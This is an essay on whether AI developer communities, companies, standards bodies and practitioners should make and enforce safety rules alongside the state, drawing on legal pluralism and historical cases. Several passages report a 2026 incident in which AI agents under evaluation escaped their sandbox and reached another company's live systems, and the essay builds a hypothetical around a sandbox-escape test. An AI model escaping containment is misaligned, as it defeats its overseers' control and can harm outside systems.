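# Self-governance by AI developers: should their communities set and enforce safety rules alongside the state?

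## What partly independent authority over AI safety would mean

Self-governance by AI developers means letting the people and organisations that build artificial intelligence make and enforce their own safety rules alongside those of governments. Some of this already happens. Companies publish the conditions under which they will hold a model back, and engineers agree on technical standards. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a shared standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

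People disagree about whether the safety rules AI developers set for themselves have any authority. Some think the rules are only good intentions, which a company can drop when they get expensive and a government can ignore. Others think a community of developers can have some authority of its own, so that it may rightly punish a member who breaks its rules, and a government that overrides those rules owes the community a reason.

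### Safety norms and the groups that make them

A safety norm is a rule about how people may train, test, secure, release or use AI systems, meant to prevent serious harm. Many norms depend on a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) to train it, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*. But the amount of training computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Ansari points out that a model can gain ability after training, for instance by reasoning at greater length or sampling many answers, so a skill that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might take 10^24 in another. A capability threshold avoids this problem by forbidding the release of a model whose dangerous ability exceeds a stated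 level. Someone then has to decide how to measure that ability, and much of the case for self-governance starts from the fact that many of the people who know how to do so work for developers.

Other norms require a test before release. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before the public gets them. Some norms confine a system while its developer studies it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want an independent supervisor with the power to stop a developer from letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. They have in mind a July 2026 case in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI got out of their sandbox and reached another company's live systems. Still other norms limit how a system is used. Anthropic, which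 makes the Claude models, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The phrase "developer community" covers three kinds of group that might make such norms. The first is the companies that build AI models, above all the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose ones. A company's rules bind its staff and, through contracts, its customers. The second is the bodies that write technical standards, which usually cannot compel anyone to follow them. The third is the researchers, engineers and open-source contributors who do the work. Their convictions can conflict with their employer's interest, as when Jacob Coxon,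 who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Open-source contributors may not be working for an employer. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), there is no company to place a supervisor in, and the open-model community would have to work out its own form of independent challenge.

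### Moore's garment trade

Anthropologists of law call a group that partly governs itself a "semi-autonomous social field". Moore (1973) used this name in *Law and Social Change* and proposed studying such fields. A semi-autonomous field can make rules and "coerce or induce compliance to them", but it is part of a larger society whose laws and decisions can affect it. A company can be a semi-autonomous field, and so can a market in which several companies deal with one another.

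Her example is New York's trade in expensive ready-made dresses. A jobber has the dresses designed, supplies the cloth and shows the finished garments to retailers. A contractor runs the workshop that cuts and sews them. A contract with the garment workers' union fixes wages and hours, but nobody could make a profit while keeping to it. Each design sells only for a short time, so the workshop runs well past the permitted hours when orders arrive, and the contractor pays idle workers in slack months. The union's business agent, whose job is to enforce the contract, ignores the violations. In return the contractor gives him whiskey at Christmas, makes his wife dresses worth about $300 each at retail, and may visit him when he is in hospital. No court would enforce these favours, but a contractor who neglected them would go out of business.

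Moore based this account on a single informant and some books, without fieldwork, so it shows how such a field can work but not how common the pattern is. People comply because they want to stay in the trade, and the penalties range from lost money and reputation to exclusion. The arrangement still depends on the state, because the union agent has something to trade only as long as labour law lets him enforce the contract. AI companies are in a comparable position. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Tam describes in *United States* (2026), has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Once a company's own rule is public, employees, customers and rivals can hold the company to it.

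The example ought to worry admirers of self-governance as well, because the dress trade's unwritten rules worked well enough to defeat the limits on hours that the union had won on paper. A group can be very good at enforcing bad rules, and Moore's concept describes groups without establishing which of them deserve independence. She also thought complete autonomy and complete domination were rare, if they exist at all. State law is hierarchical, so no group inside a modern state could be fully autonomous in law, but even armies and prisons have some autonomy. AI developers will therefore have some autonomy whatever anyone decides, and the argument is over how much they should have and over which powers.

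### Four powers

In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, AI policy writer Dean Ball defines governing as setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, resolving disputes about them, and holding violators to account. For AI safety, it helps to consider these four powers separately, because a group can have one without the others.

Developers who make the safety rules choose the test and the pass mark, so they can choose a test that their own models pass and a smaller competitor's fail. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who was writing them. A rule-making body is captured when it comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

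Monitoring means finding out whether developers follow the rules, which requires access to models, records and staff. It does not include the power to stop developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe building, checking and stopping as separate abilities held by different parties. In their account, companies build and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot halt a release.

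Sanctioning means penalising those who break the rules. Private groups cannot imprison anyone, which Ball considers an advantage because it makes it safer to let them change their rules quickly. They can expel members, though this is only a penalty if membership is worth having. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks disciplined one another through their clearing house. If there were rumours about a member, the clearing house inspected its books and published the findings, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this as an example of supervision that began by agreement among the supervised.

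The last power, settling disputes, gets the least attention. Somebody has to decide whether a model failed, whether the rule applies, and whether the test was sound. If the people who make the rules also hear the appeals, a member who suspects them of favouring themselves has no one else in the group to appeal to, and will probably go to court.

### A scale of independence

These powers can rest on different foundations, which can be ordered by how much a group depends on others for its authority.

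Advice is the weakest form of this authority. King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace in December 2026, with executives from the large developers present. The principles were not designed to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped to draft the ten principles but none has formally signed them, and that the principles include no enforcement or duty to report.

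A voluntary pledge is a developer's promise. Ten AI companies and six governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026, and the companies promised to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was still unclear how anyone would enforce the promise. The White House Accord, which six American companies signed that September, is also a pledge, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

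Delegated authority is power that the state lends to a private body and can take back. The state usually lends it to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which writes and enforces binding rules for its industry. A government agency supervises the SRO and approves, changes or vetoes what it does. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body partly modelled on FINRA. As described, it would be closer to a pledge than to an SRO, because it would reportedly have no government oversight and, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, its enforcement powers remain undefined.

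Inherent authority is at the far end. A group has it because of what the group is and does, whether or not the state recognises it, so the state can violate that authority but cannot take it back.

Contracts are hard to place on this scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to halt, for example, a training run above a stated size. The contract would bind the developer more tightly than a pledge and would need no new statute, but it would still depend on the state's courts. The scale also doesn't measure strictness, since a company might keep a pledge carefully while an SRO with broad powers does nothing.

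Political theorists have long debated whether any authority exists independently of the state. Sovereignty is final authority to make and enforce rules within a territory. Monism is the view that all legitimate binding authority in a society comes from the state or exists by its permission. Political pluralism holds that associations have authority of their own, and that the state is one association among several and not the source of the others' powers.

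Political pluralism is distinct from legal pluralism, which Sally Engle Merry, in *Legal Pluralism*, describes as a situation where two or more legal systems coexist in the same social field. Legal pluralism is a matter of observation, so a monist can agree that the dress trade has binding customs, and accept Moore's conclusion that the state has no monopoly on binding rules or effective sanctions, while denying that judges or ministers have any obligation to respect those customs. A political pluralist could also accept one of the Dumfries House Principles, that "technical power confers no right to govern", because on the pluralist view a group's authority comes from its shared life and purpose, not from owning the largest computers.

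### A case to decide

Suppose most frontier developers form an association that forbids its members to release any model that fails a test of whether it tries to escape a sandbox. One member's new model fails, but the member thinks the test is badly designed and wants to release the model anyway. A government department wants to use the model to look for weaknesses in public computer networks. No statute mentions the test. Who decides whether the member may release the model, and by what right?

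If the association only gives advice, the member may ignore it. If the member made a pledge, it breaks its word and perhaps loses its good reputation. Under delegated authority, the association can punish the member, and the supervisor can overrule the association. The case is harder under inherent authority, because the association could then say that the department does wrong by helping a member defy it, even if every court sides with the department. Much also depends on whether the department acts as a customer, with no better claim to the model than a bank has, or as an arm of the state, which may claim to speak for everyone the association leaves out. If the legislature then passed a law ordering the release, a monist would regard the matter as closed.

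The closest real case is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the two limits on use. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let it bar its contractors from using the company's products. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court threw out one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other in September by two votes to one, a ruling Anthropic has challenged. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute before the California court concerns the risk from an "adversary", while the other concerns the risk from "any person". Both courts were deciding what the government may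 do to a supplier whose terms it will not accept, which is a narrower question than who may make safety rules. The imagined case is also harder in one respect, because the developer and the department want the same thing and the association opposes both, whereas Anthropic was defending its own limits against the government.

Five positions offer an answer.

1. Associations have authority that the state did not give them, and a community of AI developers might be such an association.
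2. The people who build AI should govern their own practice, much as members of a profession do.
3. Standards bodies should write the technical rules.
4. An industry body should make and enforce the rules while a government agency supervises it.
5. Only public authority should bind AI developers.

They disagree on three points. The first is whether AI developers are enough like churches or professions, the groups that defenders of independent authority usually have in mind, or whether a company with investors to repay is too different. The second is whether self-governing groups restrain their members when restraint costs money. The third is how much independence the law allows, since an agreement among competitors to keep a product off the market can look like a cartel whatever their reasons.

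## Position one: associations have authority the state did not give them

Most associations exist before any official notices them. Friends start a club, workers form a union, or believers meet in somebody's house, and they register later, if at all. Political pluralists think the authority of such groups also arises without the state. If the pluralists are right, AI developers might have such authority too, provided they form the relevant kind of association.

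### Real groups and legal fictions

The theory grew out of a dispute among lawyers about corporations. A corporation can own land and go to court, like a human being. The "concession theory" holds that it is a person only by a legal fiction, which the state grants for convenience. Figgis (1913), in *Churches in the Modern State*, traced the finished version of this idea to a thirteenth-century canon lawyer, later Pope Innocent IV, who needed a way to classify the Church's many cathedral chapters and religious orders. Figgis, an Anglican priest and historian, thought the concession theory misdescribed how people live. He followed the German legal historian Otto von Gierke, who held that a lasting union of people has a real personality and will, which the law recognises but does not create.

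The English legal historian F. W. Maitland translated a small part of Gierke's work. In *Studies in the Problem of Sovereignty*, Laski (1917) quotes Maitland's description of a fellowship as "no fiction, no symbol, no piece of the State's machinery, but a living organism".

The case for this mystical-sounding language rests mostly on ordinary observation. People who unite for a permanent purpose begin to act as one, and belonging to the group changes what they want as well as what they do. Figgis thought judges could not ignore this for long. In 1875 Parliament had withheld corporate status from trade unions to protect their funds from claims over their agents' acts. In the Taff Vale case the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made a union pay anyway, because it behaved so much like a person. Figgis took the judgment as evidence that corporate personality develops whether or not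 a statute provides for it. The judgment is also a warning to groups that want this status, since it can make them liable for damages.

This does not yet show that groups have authority. A gang of smugglers can act with one will and outlast its founders, but nobody thinks its rules deserve respect for that reason. To show that groups have rights because they are real, Figgis needed a case in which it was obviously wrong to deny that a group had a life of its own, and he found one in Scotland.

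### The Free Church of Scotland case

In 1712 Parliament restored the right of lay patrons to choose ministers in the Church of Scotland. According to *Church and State in Scotland*, this caused lasting resentment, and the appointment of an unknown young man as minister of Auchterarder in 1834 started a long legal fight. On 18 May 1843, 203 members of the Church's General Assembly walked out in protest at what they called an illegal usurpation of its rights. Their main aim was to keep civil courts out of spiritual matters. Laski writes that they went to a hall that supporters had prepared nearby, chose Thomas Chalmers as their moderator and constituted themselves the governing body of the Free Church of Scotland.

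In 1900 most of the Free Church merged with the United Presbyterians. A small minority, nicknamed the "Wee Frees", refused to join and sued for the church's property. They complained that the united church read the old Calvinist creed more loosely than the founders had, and that it had dropped the principle that the state should support an established church. Chalmers had kept that principle even when he left the established church, while the United Presbyterians rejected it. The Wee Frees argued that the majority had therefore stopped being the Free Church and could not take its buildings and funds.

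Richard Haldane, who represented the majority, replied that a church keeps its identity through its continuing life, as a body does while its materials change. A majority acting within the church's constitution could therefore, he said, revise its teaching. He also argued that the revision was smaller than it looked, because two rival doctrines of salvation were equivalent when considered philosophically. When he told Lord James of Hereford that the judge was assuming a God who acts like a man, in space and time, Lord James replied that he had been unaware of it.

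The Lords decided for the Wee Frees in 1904. They held that the property was subject to a trust for the church's original principles, that the union was *ultra vires* (beyond the church's powers), and that all the property belonged to the minority. Lord Macnaghten, one of two dissenting judges, asked whether the Free Church had been from birth "a dead branch, and not a living Church". Nobody could carry the judgment out. People rioted in several places, and Parliament soon passed an Act under which commissioners divided the property between the two sides.

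Figgis argued that although the judges said they would not meddle in theology, they had to work out for themselves what the creed allowed because they would look only at the terms of the trust. Had they accepted that a church can develop, they could simply have asked whether the body with constitutional authority in the church had approved the change and declared it faithful to the church's spirit. If it had, Figgis thought, a court should inquire no further.

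It is a good argument, though Figgis said little about the case for the Lords' decision. Donors had given money to a church that taught certain things, and the minority still taught them. If a majority alone can decide where the property goes, nobody protects the dissenters or the dead donors. Parliament also rescued the majority by using exactly the kind of supreme power that Figgis distrusted. The case shows that outsiders can do real damage when they rule on a group's inner life, but not that groups can do without a superior.

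### The argument in four premises

The pluralists did not set out their case as a single proof, but it can take the following form.

1. Groups exist and act as units before the state recognises them.
2. A group's rules bind its members through their loyalty and consent.
3. The state also depends on consent, and has to earn obedience case by case.
4. A group that is competent in its own function deserves deference there.

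A group may therefore have authority over its members, within its own field, that the state did not give it and should not override merely because it is the state.

The Free Church and the trade unions support the claim that groups exist before the state recognises them. Figgis also cited families, universities and medieval guilds. He allowed that the state may ask for registration, a constitution and some proof of permanence, rather than accept any group on its own word. But registering a group does not create it, just as issuing a birth certificate does not create a child.

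Figgis observed that clubs, unions, colleges and professions all make rules, carry them out and judge disputes, though only for their own members. He thought people confused the right to choose one's beliefs with a right to stay in a society while working against it. Nobody expects to be president of a pro-tariff club while campaigning for free trade. More controversially, he thought members consent to a body that can change. A London club had raised its subscription and expelled a member who refused to pay the extra. The court sided with the member because his contract dated from his election to the club. Figgis thought this absurd, since the man could then enjoy every later improvement to the club at other people's expense. The same question of whether later rules bind existing members would arise for any safety association whose members joined before it wrote its hardest test.

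Laski, a young English political scientist then at Harvard, argued that the state's sovereignty is no more than its ability to win assent, which it must win again on each occasion by the worth of what it asks. He replied to lawyers who called Parliament supreme that no statute could stop the English from being Roman Catholics. In wartime, the state may order a man to fight while the Quakers tell him to refuse. Laski thought that calling the state's demand overriding did not settle the conflict, because it was overriding only from the state's point of view. Striking miners in South Wales, Unionists in Ulster and militant suffragists had all recently put another group before the state.

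Governments plainly do sometimes fail to get obedience. The further claim that they have no general right to it is a moral one, which a list of successful rebels cannot prove. Loughlin (2021), in *The Political Jurisprudence of Harold J. Laski*, raises this difficulty when he asks whether the argument reduces sovereignty to mere power. Laski did have a moral standard, which was whether a demand serves the purpose for which people have a state. By that standard, a government may ask each member to contribute what he can afford to public education, but may not ask anyone to assassinate a blameless man. Nearly all actual disputes between governments and associations fall between those two examples.

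G. D. H. Cole, an English socialist, argued that an association's function entitles it to coerce its members. In *Coercion and co-ordination*, a chapter of his *Social Theory*, Cole (1920) pointed out that trade unions constantly fine and often expel members, that courts seldom object, and that the governing bodies of barristers, solicitors and doctors coerce their members with the state's approval. In his theory, an association's function is the purpose people formed it for, considered as a contribution to society as a whole. Outsiders cannot simply assign it a function that its members never had in mind, but the members cannot define the function just as they please either, because a purpose that damages other people is not part of it.

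Cole's premise therefore limits groups as well as defending them. When a job needs a single plan, two bodies trying to do it cause confusion. A body perverts its function when it serves a section of society but ought to serve everyone, and Cole's own example was a producer whose main object is profit rather than the usefulness of the goods. He also allowed that when one body perverts its function, another may have to do the work as best it can, even if it is less suited to it. By this test, an AI company would lose its claim to deference whenever it bent a safety rule to suit its investors, and a clumsy government agency might then be right to take over.

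### Where Figgis, Laski and Cole disagree

Figgis, Cole and Laski agreed that the authority of other groups does not come from the state, but they agreed on little else. Figgis believed that groups were real persons. Cole disagreed because he thought an association exists only for particular purposes and has no self beyond them, while an individual has many purposes and can always take up new ones. Laski accepted the personality of groups but put the individual at the centre, as someone who belongs to a church, a union and a state and chooses among them when they conflict.

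Figgis's version of the theory protects a group's governing body, even against the group's own dissenters, but Laski's version does not reliably protect any governing body. If the state must earn obedience case by case, so must a union, a church or a safety association. An engineer who thinks the association's test is worthless owes the association no more automatic obedience than she owes a ministry. People who quote Laski against government regulation of AI therefore have to accept the same argument against self-regulation.

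They also gave the state different roles. Figgis saw it as a society of societies that stands above the others to keep the peace among them. Laski saw it as one association among several, with only as much pre-eminence as its conduct deserves at the time. Cole wanted to move the work of co-ordination from the state to what he called, in a passage Loughlin quotes, a joint council or congress of the bodies that represent each main function in society.

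### Neighbouring theories

Other traditions defend independent groups on different grounds. The Dutch theologian and politician Abraham Kuyper argued for "sphere sovereignty" from 1880. He held that the family, the church, science and business each receive their authority directly from God, and that the state should stop one sphere from interfering with another. On this view, groups are as independent of the state as Figgis wanted. But their authority comes from God rather than from their members' loyalty, so a new association for testing software would have to show that it belongs to one of the spheres God ordained at creation.

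Subsidiarity is a principle of Catholic social teaching, which Pope Pius XI set out in the encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* in 1931. It holds that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. People often cite it to defend local or private control, but it also requires the larger body to help when the smaller one cannot cope. An association of frontier developers could appeal to subsidiarity as long as its members kept their models contained, but an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 would be a reason for a larger body to step in.

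"Associative democracy" is a plan for reform more than a theory of inherent rights. The British theorist Paul Hirst, who did much to revive interest in Figgis, Cole and Laski, proposed in *Associative Democracy* (1994) that voluntary associations should run many public services with public money. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers, writing in the United States in the early 1990s, moved further from the old pluralists. They argued that political choices largely determine which groups exist and how strong they are, so a democratic state may deliberately encourage groups that speak for neglected interests. Someone who agrees with them could still want an association to govern AI safety, but its powers would be part of a public design that the public could change. That would make it much closer to a self-regulatory organisation than to a church.

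### Modern restatements

William Galston's essay *On the reemergence of political pluralism* restates the view as a theory of limited government. He begins with three arguments for monism. Aristotle thought the political community aims at the most comprehensive good and so ranks above every other partnership. Hobbes thought divided sovereignty invites civil war. Rousseau feared that citizens with other loyalties would care too little for the common good.

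Galston argues, against Aristotle and Rousseau, that no one part of life outranks the rest on every occasion. Religion, for instance, has a value of its own even when it does nothing for politics or makes trouble for it. He illustrates this with Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which King Creon forbids a woman to bury her brother, who died attacking the city. Creon has real duties to the city, but he is ruined because he extends political authority to a matter of kinship. Another example is the American case of *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, in which the Supreme Court held that Oregon could require children to attend school but not a public one, so parents and government each kept some authority over the same child.

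Galston's essay answers Hobbes differently and partly concedes his point. A pluralist state keeps its monopoly of legitimate force, except in self-defence, and it co-ordinates the other spheres and settles their disputes, but it may not behave as though it had made them. Galston offers no formula for drawing the lines and leaves them to what he calls casuistry, the careful comparison of cases. That is reasonable for schools and churches, which have centuries of cases to compare, but AI developers have only a handful, most of them from 2026.

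Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli's *The Structure of Pluralism* (2014) draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to explain why an association's commands can bind people. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. An association can meet that condition, as a state can. This looks like the most promising argument for AI developers, since it doesn't require an ancient tradition or a belief that groups have souls. A company that sincerely wants to avoid disaster may judge its own model too kindly, and may serve its aim better by deferring to a test that its rivals helped write. But the association keeps its authority only while it is the better judge, and someone must be able to check whether it is.

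### Who arbitrates?

When an association and a government department want opposite things done with the same AI model, somebody eventually has to decide, whereas two churches can mostly ignore each other. Ernest Barker, who taught Laski at Oxford, had considerable sympathy with the pluralists but insisted that the state must adjust the relations of groups to one another, to their members and to itself. The German jurist Carl Schmitt criticized Cole and Laski more harshly around 1930. He argued that in the extreme case someone has the last word, and that whoever has it is sovereign, even if the pluralists call it something else.

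Laski mostly accepted the consequence. He admitted that his view allowed "a hint of anarchy", but he thought the monists could not prevent it either, since a state that pushes its members too far meets resistance under any theory. He added that progress comes from variety and disagreement. This is plausible as an account of politics over decades, but it is not much use to people who must decide within days whether to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies if publishing them turns out to be a mistake.

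Cole's joint council can reach a decision. But somebody would have to decide which bodies sit on it and how many votes each has, and its rulings would have to bind the groups that lose. Such a council is hard to distinguish from a sovereign parliament with an unusual electoral system.

Figgis gave the better answer before most of his critics wrote. He said that groups need "a strong power above them" to prevent injustice between them and to secure their rights, and Galston's essay takes much the same line. The power to settle a dispute over authority differs from being the source of that authority, just as a judge who fixes the boundary between two farms does not become the owner of both. Schmitt would rightly say that a judge who can move every boundary can reduce a farm to nothing, so a pluralist who accepts an arbiter should admit that the group has no veto left. The group keeps a claim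 that the arbiter ought to weigh and a right to be given reasons when it loses, which are worth having but amount to much less than sovereignty.

### Members and outsiders

Groups can also oppress their members. In *Rationalism, Pluralism, and Freedom* (2015), Jacob Levy argues that liberals have long been divided between those who fear local and private oppression, and so look to the central state for protection, and those who fear the central state and look to groups. He thinks both fears are well founded and that no general theory will reconcile them. Pluralists usually reply that unhappy members can leave. Galston relies on this reply in his essay, and argues that enforcing exit rights and the basic rights of citizens will usually be enough, with direct intervention reserved for some abuses.

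The strength of this reply depends on what members lose by leaving. Someone who resigns from a musical society loses some pleasant evenings, but the Wee Frees would have lost buildings their own side had helped to pay for. If every large customer and insurer came to require membership in an AI safety association, a small developer could leave it only by leaving the market, so its continued membership would be little evidence of consent. Anyone designing such an association faces a trade-off, because expulsion has to hurt if the rules are to work, but the more it hurts, the less the members' consent can justify the association's authority.

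The freedom to leave an association does nothing for people who were never members. This objection matters more for AI than for most churches, because safety rules mainly protect outsiders. A developer that defines "safe to release" badly can harm people who have never heard of the company. The pluralists did consider outsiders. Figgis said the state must restrain groups from injustice to one another and to individuals, and Cole called a purpose anti-social when its pursuit takes away from the good of others. But their cases were mostly about a group's control of its own doctrine, funds and membership, where outsiders had little at stake, since a church that defines salvation badly harms, at worst, those who believe it.

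Figgis did briefly consider businesses. He imagined a critic asking why anyone should fight for the rights of corporations when the country already suffers under their tyranny. He replied that companies will exist in any complex society, and that the fault lies in the legal theory that treats them as fictions. This explains why a theory of groups is necessary, but not why a powerful company should have more independence than it already has.

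### Laski's change of mind

Loughlin traces how Laski moved away from the pluralism he held in 1917. In *A Grammar of Politics* (1925), Laski called the state the keystone of the social arch and gave it supremacy over other institutions, although he still described authority as federal and wanted government to consult the groups its decisions affected. In the 1930s he concluded that the state was the instrument of whichever class owned the means of production. He wrote that he now saw his pluralism as a stage on the road to Marxism.

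The reasons Laski gave in the 1930s for his retreat bear on companies, though they don't refute his earlier book or show that a Quaker meeting lacks authority over Quakers. He came to think that free association means little where a few people own most of what everyone else needs, because the same few will then dominate both the groups and the government. Loughlin reports that even in 1925 Laski wanted the nation to own monopolistic industries that were essential to the community's welfare, such as the railways, and private firms to have the trades in which the public had less at stake. If frontier AI became a monopolistic and essential industry, it would be odd to cite Laski, the most famous of the English pluralists, in support of its independence.

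A defender can reply that Figgis's argument holds without Laski's, because it never depended on treating the state as one group among equals. Laski's later worry about concentrated ownership is a reason not to apply the argument to certain companies, but it does not justify excluding every association. That seems right, and it leaves a narrower theory than the one Laski began with.

### What the argument would give AI developers

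The classic pluralists wrote long before AI, and Galston does not mention it in his essay. Direct applications of their theory to AI developers appear to be scarce, so the case has to be built from the theory's premises. It assumes that developers satisfy those premises, which is open to question because companies with shareholders are not obviously comparable to the Free Church.

An association of developers could then make safety rules for its members without waiting for a statute, and could tighten them later through the procedure in its constitution. A member who disliked a new test could argue against it or resign, but could not stay and ignore it. Courts would ask whether the association had followed its own procedure, and would be slow to rule on whether the test was good. The parallel with the Scottish judges and their creed is inexact here, because outside experts can rerun a sandbox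 test and report what happened, whereas nobody can bring a court evidence about which reading of the Westminster Confession is true. The case for deference is therefore weaker on technical questions than on doctrine, and it weakens further as more people outside the companies learn to do the testing.

The argument would not give the association authority over developers who never joined, or excuse its members from laws that protect the public. Figgis also thought it neither right nor prudent for an established church to demand complete independence while it enjoyed special privileges. By the same reasoning, an association that asked for special treatment under competition law could hardly object if the state attached conditions.

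If the member's model fails the sandbox test, then, the association may forbid its release under the association's own rules and expel the member for going ahead. A member who thinks the test is badly designed should raise that inside the association. The government department does some wrong if it encourages a member to break a promise to the others merely because it wants the model, since being part of the state is not by itself a reason. It would need to show that the weaknesses in public networks are serious and that it has no safer way to find them. If it can show that, Laski would tell the member to follow the better claim, and Cole would ask whether the association was really preventing escapes or keeping a competitor off the market.

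The member might also resign from the association and release the model the next day. The pluralist argument allows this, because the association's authority comes from membership and ends with it. If the model is truly dangerous, only a body with power over non-members can stop the release. The theory therefore defends the association well against interference, but leaves it weakest when people most want safety rules.

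If a statute ordered the release, a monist would consider the argument settled, but a pluralist would not. Figgis discusses Mr Justice Darling, a judge who had to deal with an Act that allowed a man to marry his dead wife's sister. The Church had treated such marriages as contrary to the law of God. Darling remarked that they had been contrary to it only because a statute condemned them, and that they no longer were. Figgis did not dispute that courts must apply an Act of Parliament, but he objected to the idea that an Act could rewrite the Church's own standard. By the same reasoning, a legislature could make it lawful to release the model and could punish anyone who obstructed the release. But it could not turn a failed test into a pass, and the association would do nothing wrong by continuing to say that the model had failed.

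## Position two: the people who build AI should govern their own practice

An association of AI companies represents employers. Some people would rather give authority over safety rules to the researchers and engineers who build AI, whoever employs them. An engineer who moved from OpenAI to Google would then keep the same professional duties, and neither company could release her from them.

The main reason for this position is that the people who build AI are the first to find out about problems. When a model tries to escape from its sandbox, the staff running the test know before any director or official does, and they can usually tell a real attempt from a fault in the test. They are also hard to replace, which gives them leverage over their employers. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon,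 and Google did not renew it.

But staff can use the same power for other ends. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had a duty to put OpenAI's mission before its profits, while many staff held equity whose value depended on the outcome. Supporters of this position therefore need to explain how people in the same line of work come to hold one another to rules, as well as show that staff have bargaining power.

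### Durkheim's occupational groups

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave such an account in lectures he wrote in the 1890s, published after his death as *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*. He observed that soldiers, priests and lawyers have duties that other people don't. Because the public doesn't do this work, it takes only a mild interest in breaches, so the duties survive only where colleagues are organised enough to enforce them. Business people had no such organisation, so Durkheim thought their ideas of what they owed to customers and competitors were vague. He considered this a public danger, since most people now spent their days in industry or commerce, and someone who follows no rule but self-interest at work is unlikely to become public-spirited outside it.

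He did not think the state could supply the missing rules, because it is too far from the work and its laws are too uniform for industries that differ and keep changing. He wanted each industry to elect a council that would regulate wages, working conditions and the behaviour of competitors within general principles laid down by the state. The councils had to be national, because he believed the medieval guilds had declined when trade outgrew the towns they governed. He didn't much care whether membership was compulsory, because he expected anyone who stayed outside to be too weak to want to remain there.

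Much of this applies to AI. Few outsiders can tell a good safety test from a bad one, so few will be angry about a bad one until something goes wrong. But Durkheim's councils would have included employers, so his argument supports self-government by the whole industry more than by its engineers. He also thought that a group strong enough to discipline its members could oppress them, and he relied on the state to prevent this. He was too confident that people who work together will develop good morals. In the garment trade that Moore described, close relationships and strict customs helped everyone evade the limits on working hours.

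### Polanyi's republic of science

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi described how scientists maintain shared standards through their authority over one another, without a governing council. He compared them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle together. Nobody can plan the work in advance, so each person watches what the others have fitted and adds whatever pieces they can. Scientists judge one another's work in a similar way. Each is competent to judge only a small part of science, but that part includes the fields next to their own, and these areas of competence overlap until they cover the whole. Referees and appointment committees apply the shared standards, and a scientist who ignores those standards will struggle to publish or find a post.

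Mutual criticism of this kind would be a good way to find out whether a sandbox test measures what it is meant to. But critics need to see the work, and frontier developers keep their models' weights and much of their training data secret.

Polanyi's scientists were also judging whether a result was true and interesting, not whether it was safe. He recalled that when someone asked him and Bertrand Russell on a BBC programme in January 1945 what technical uses relativity might have, neither could think of one. The first atomic explosion came a few months later. Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can steer science towards useful results, but it is equally good evidence that scientists can be poor judges of what others will do with their discoveries.

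### What practitioners can enforce now

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the largest society of computing professionals. Under its 2018 code, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems, and may have to blow the whistle if their managers ignore a danger. ACM also publishes case studies and an "Ask an Ethicist" blog. The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) puts public safety first and requires members to disclose dangers promptly. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, issued jointly by ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, comes closest of the three to a release rule, since engineers may approve software only if they have good grounds to believe that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests.

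Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* that professional associations have historically used codes to persuade the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. A review board was supposed to make the code a deterrent. The ACM and the IEEE can both expel members who break their codes, but people can train models without belonging to either, so an expelled engineer can keep doing the same work.

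AI conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds, which matters to researchers because publications can help their careers. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020. Reviewers can refer a troubling paper to specialists, and the programme chairs can ask for changes or reject it. This penalty doesn't affect a company that announces its model on its own website, and the review happens only after the research is finished.

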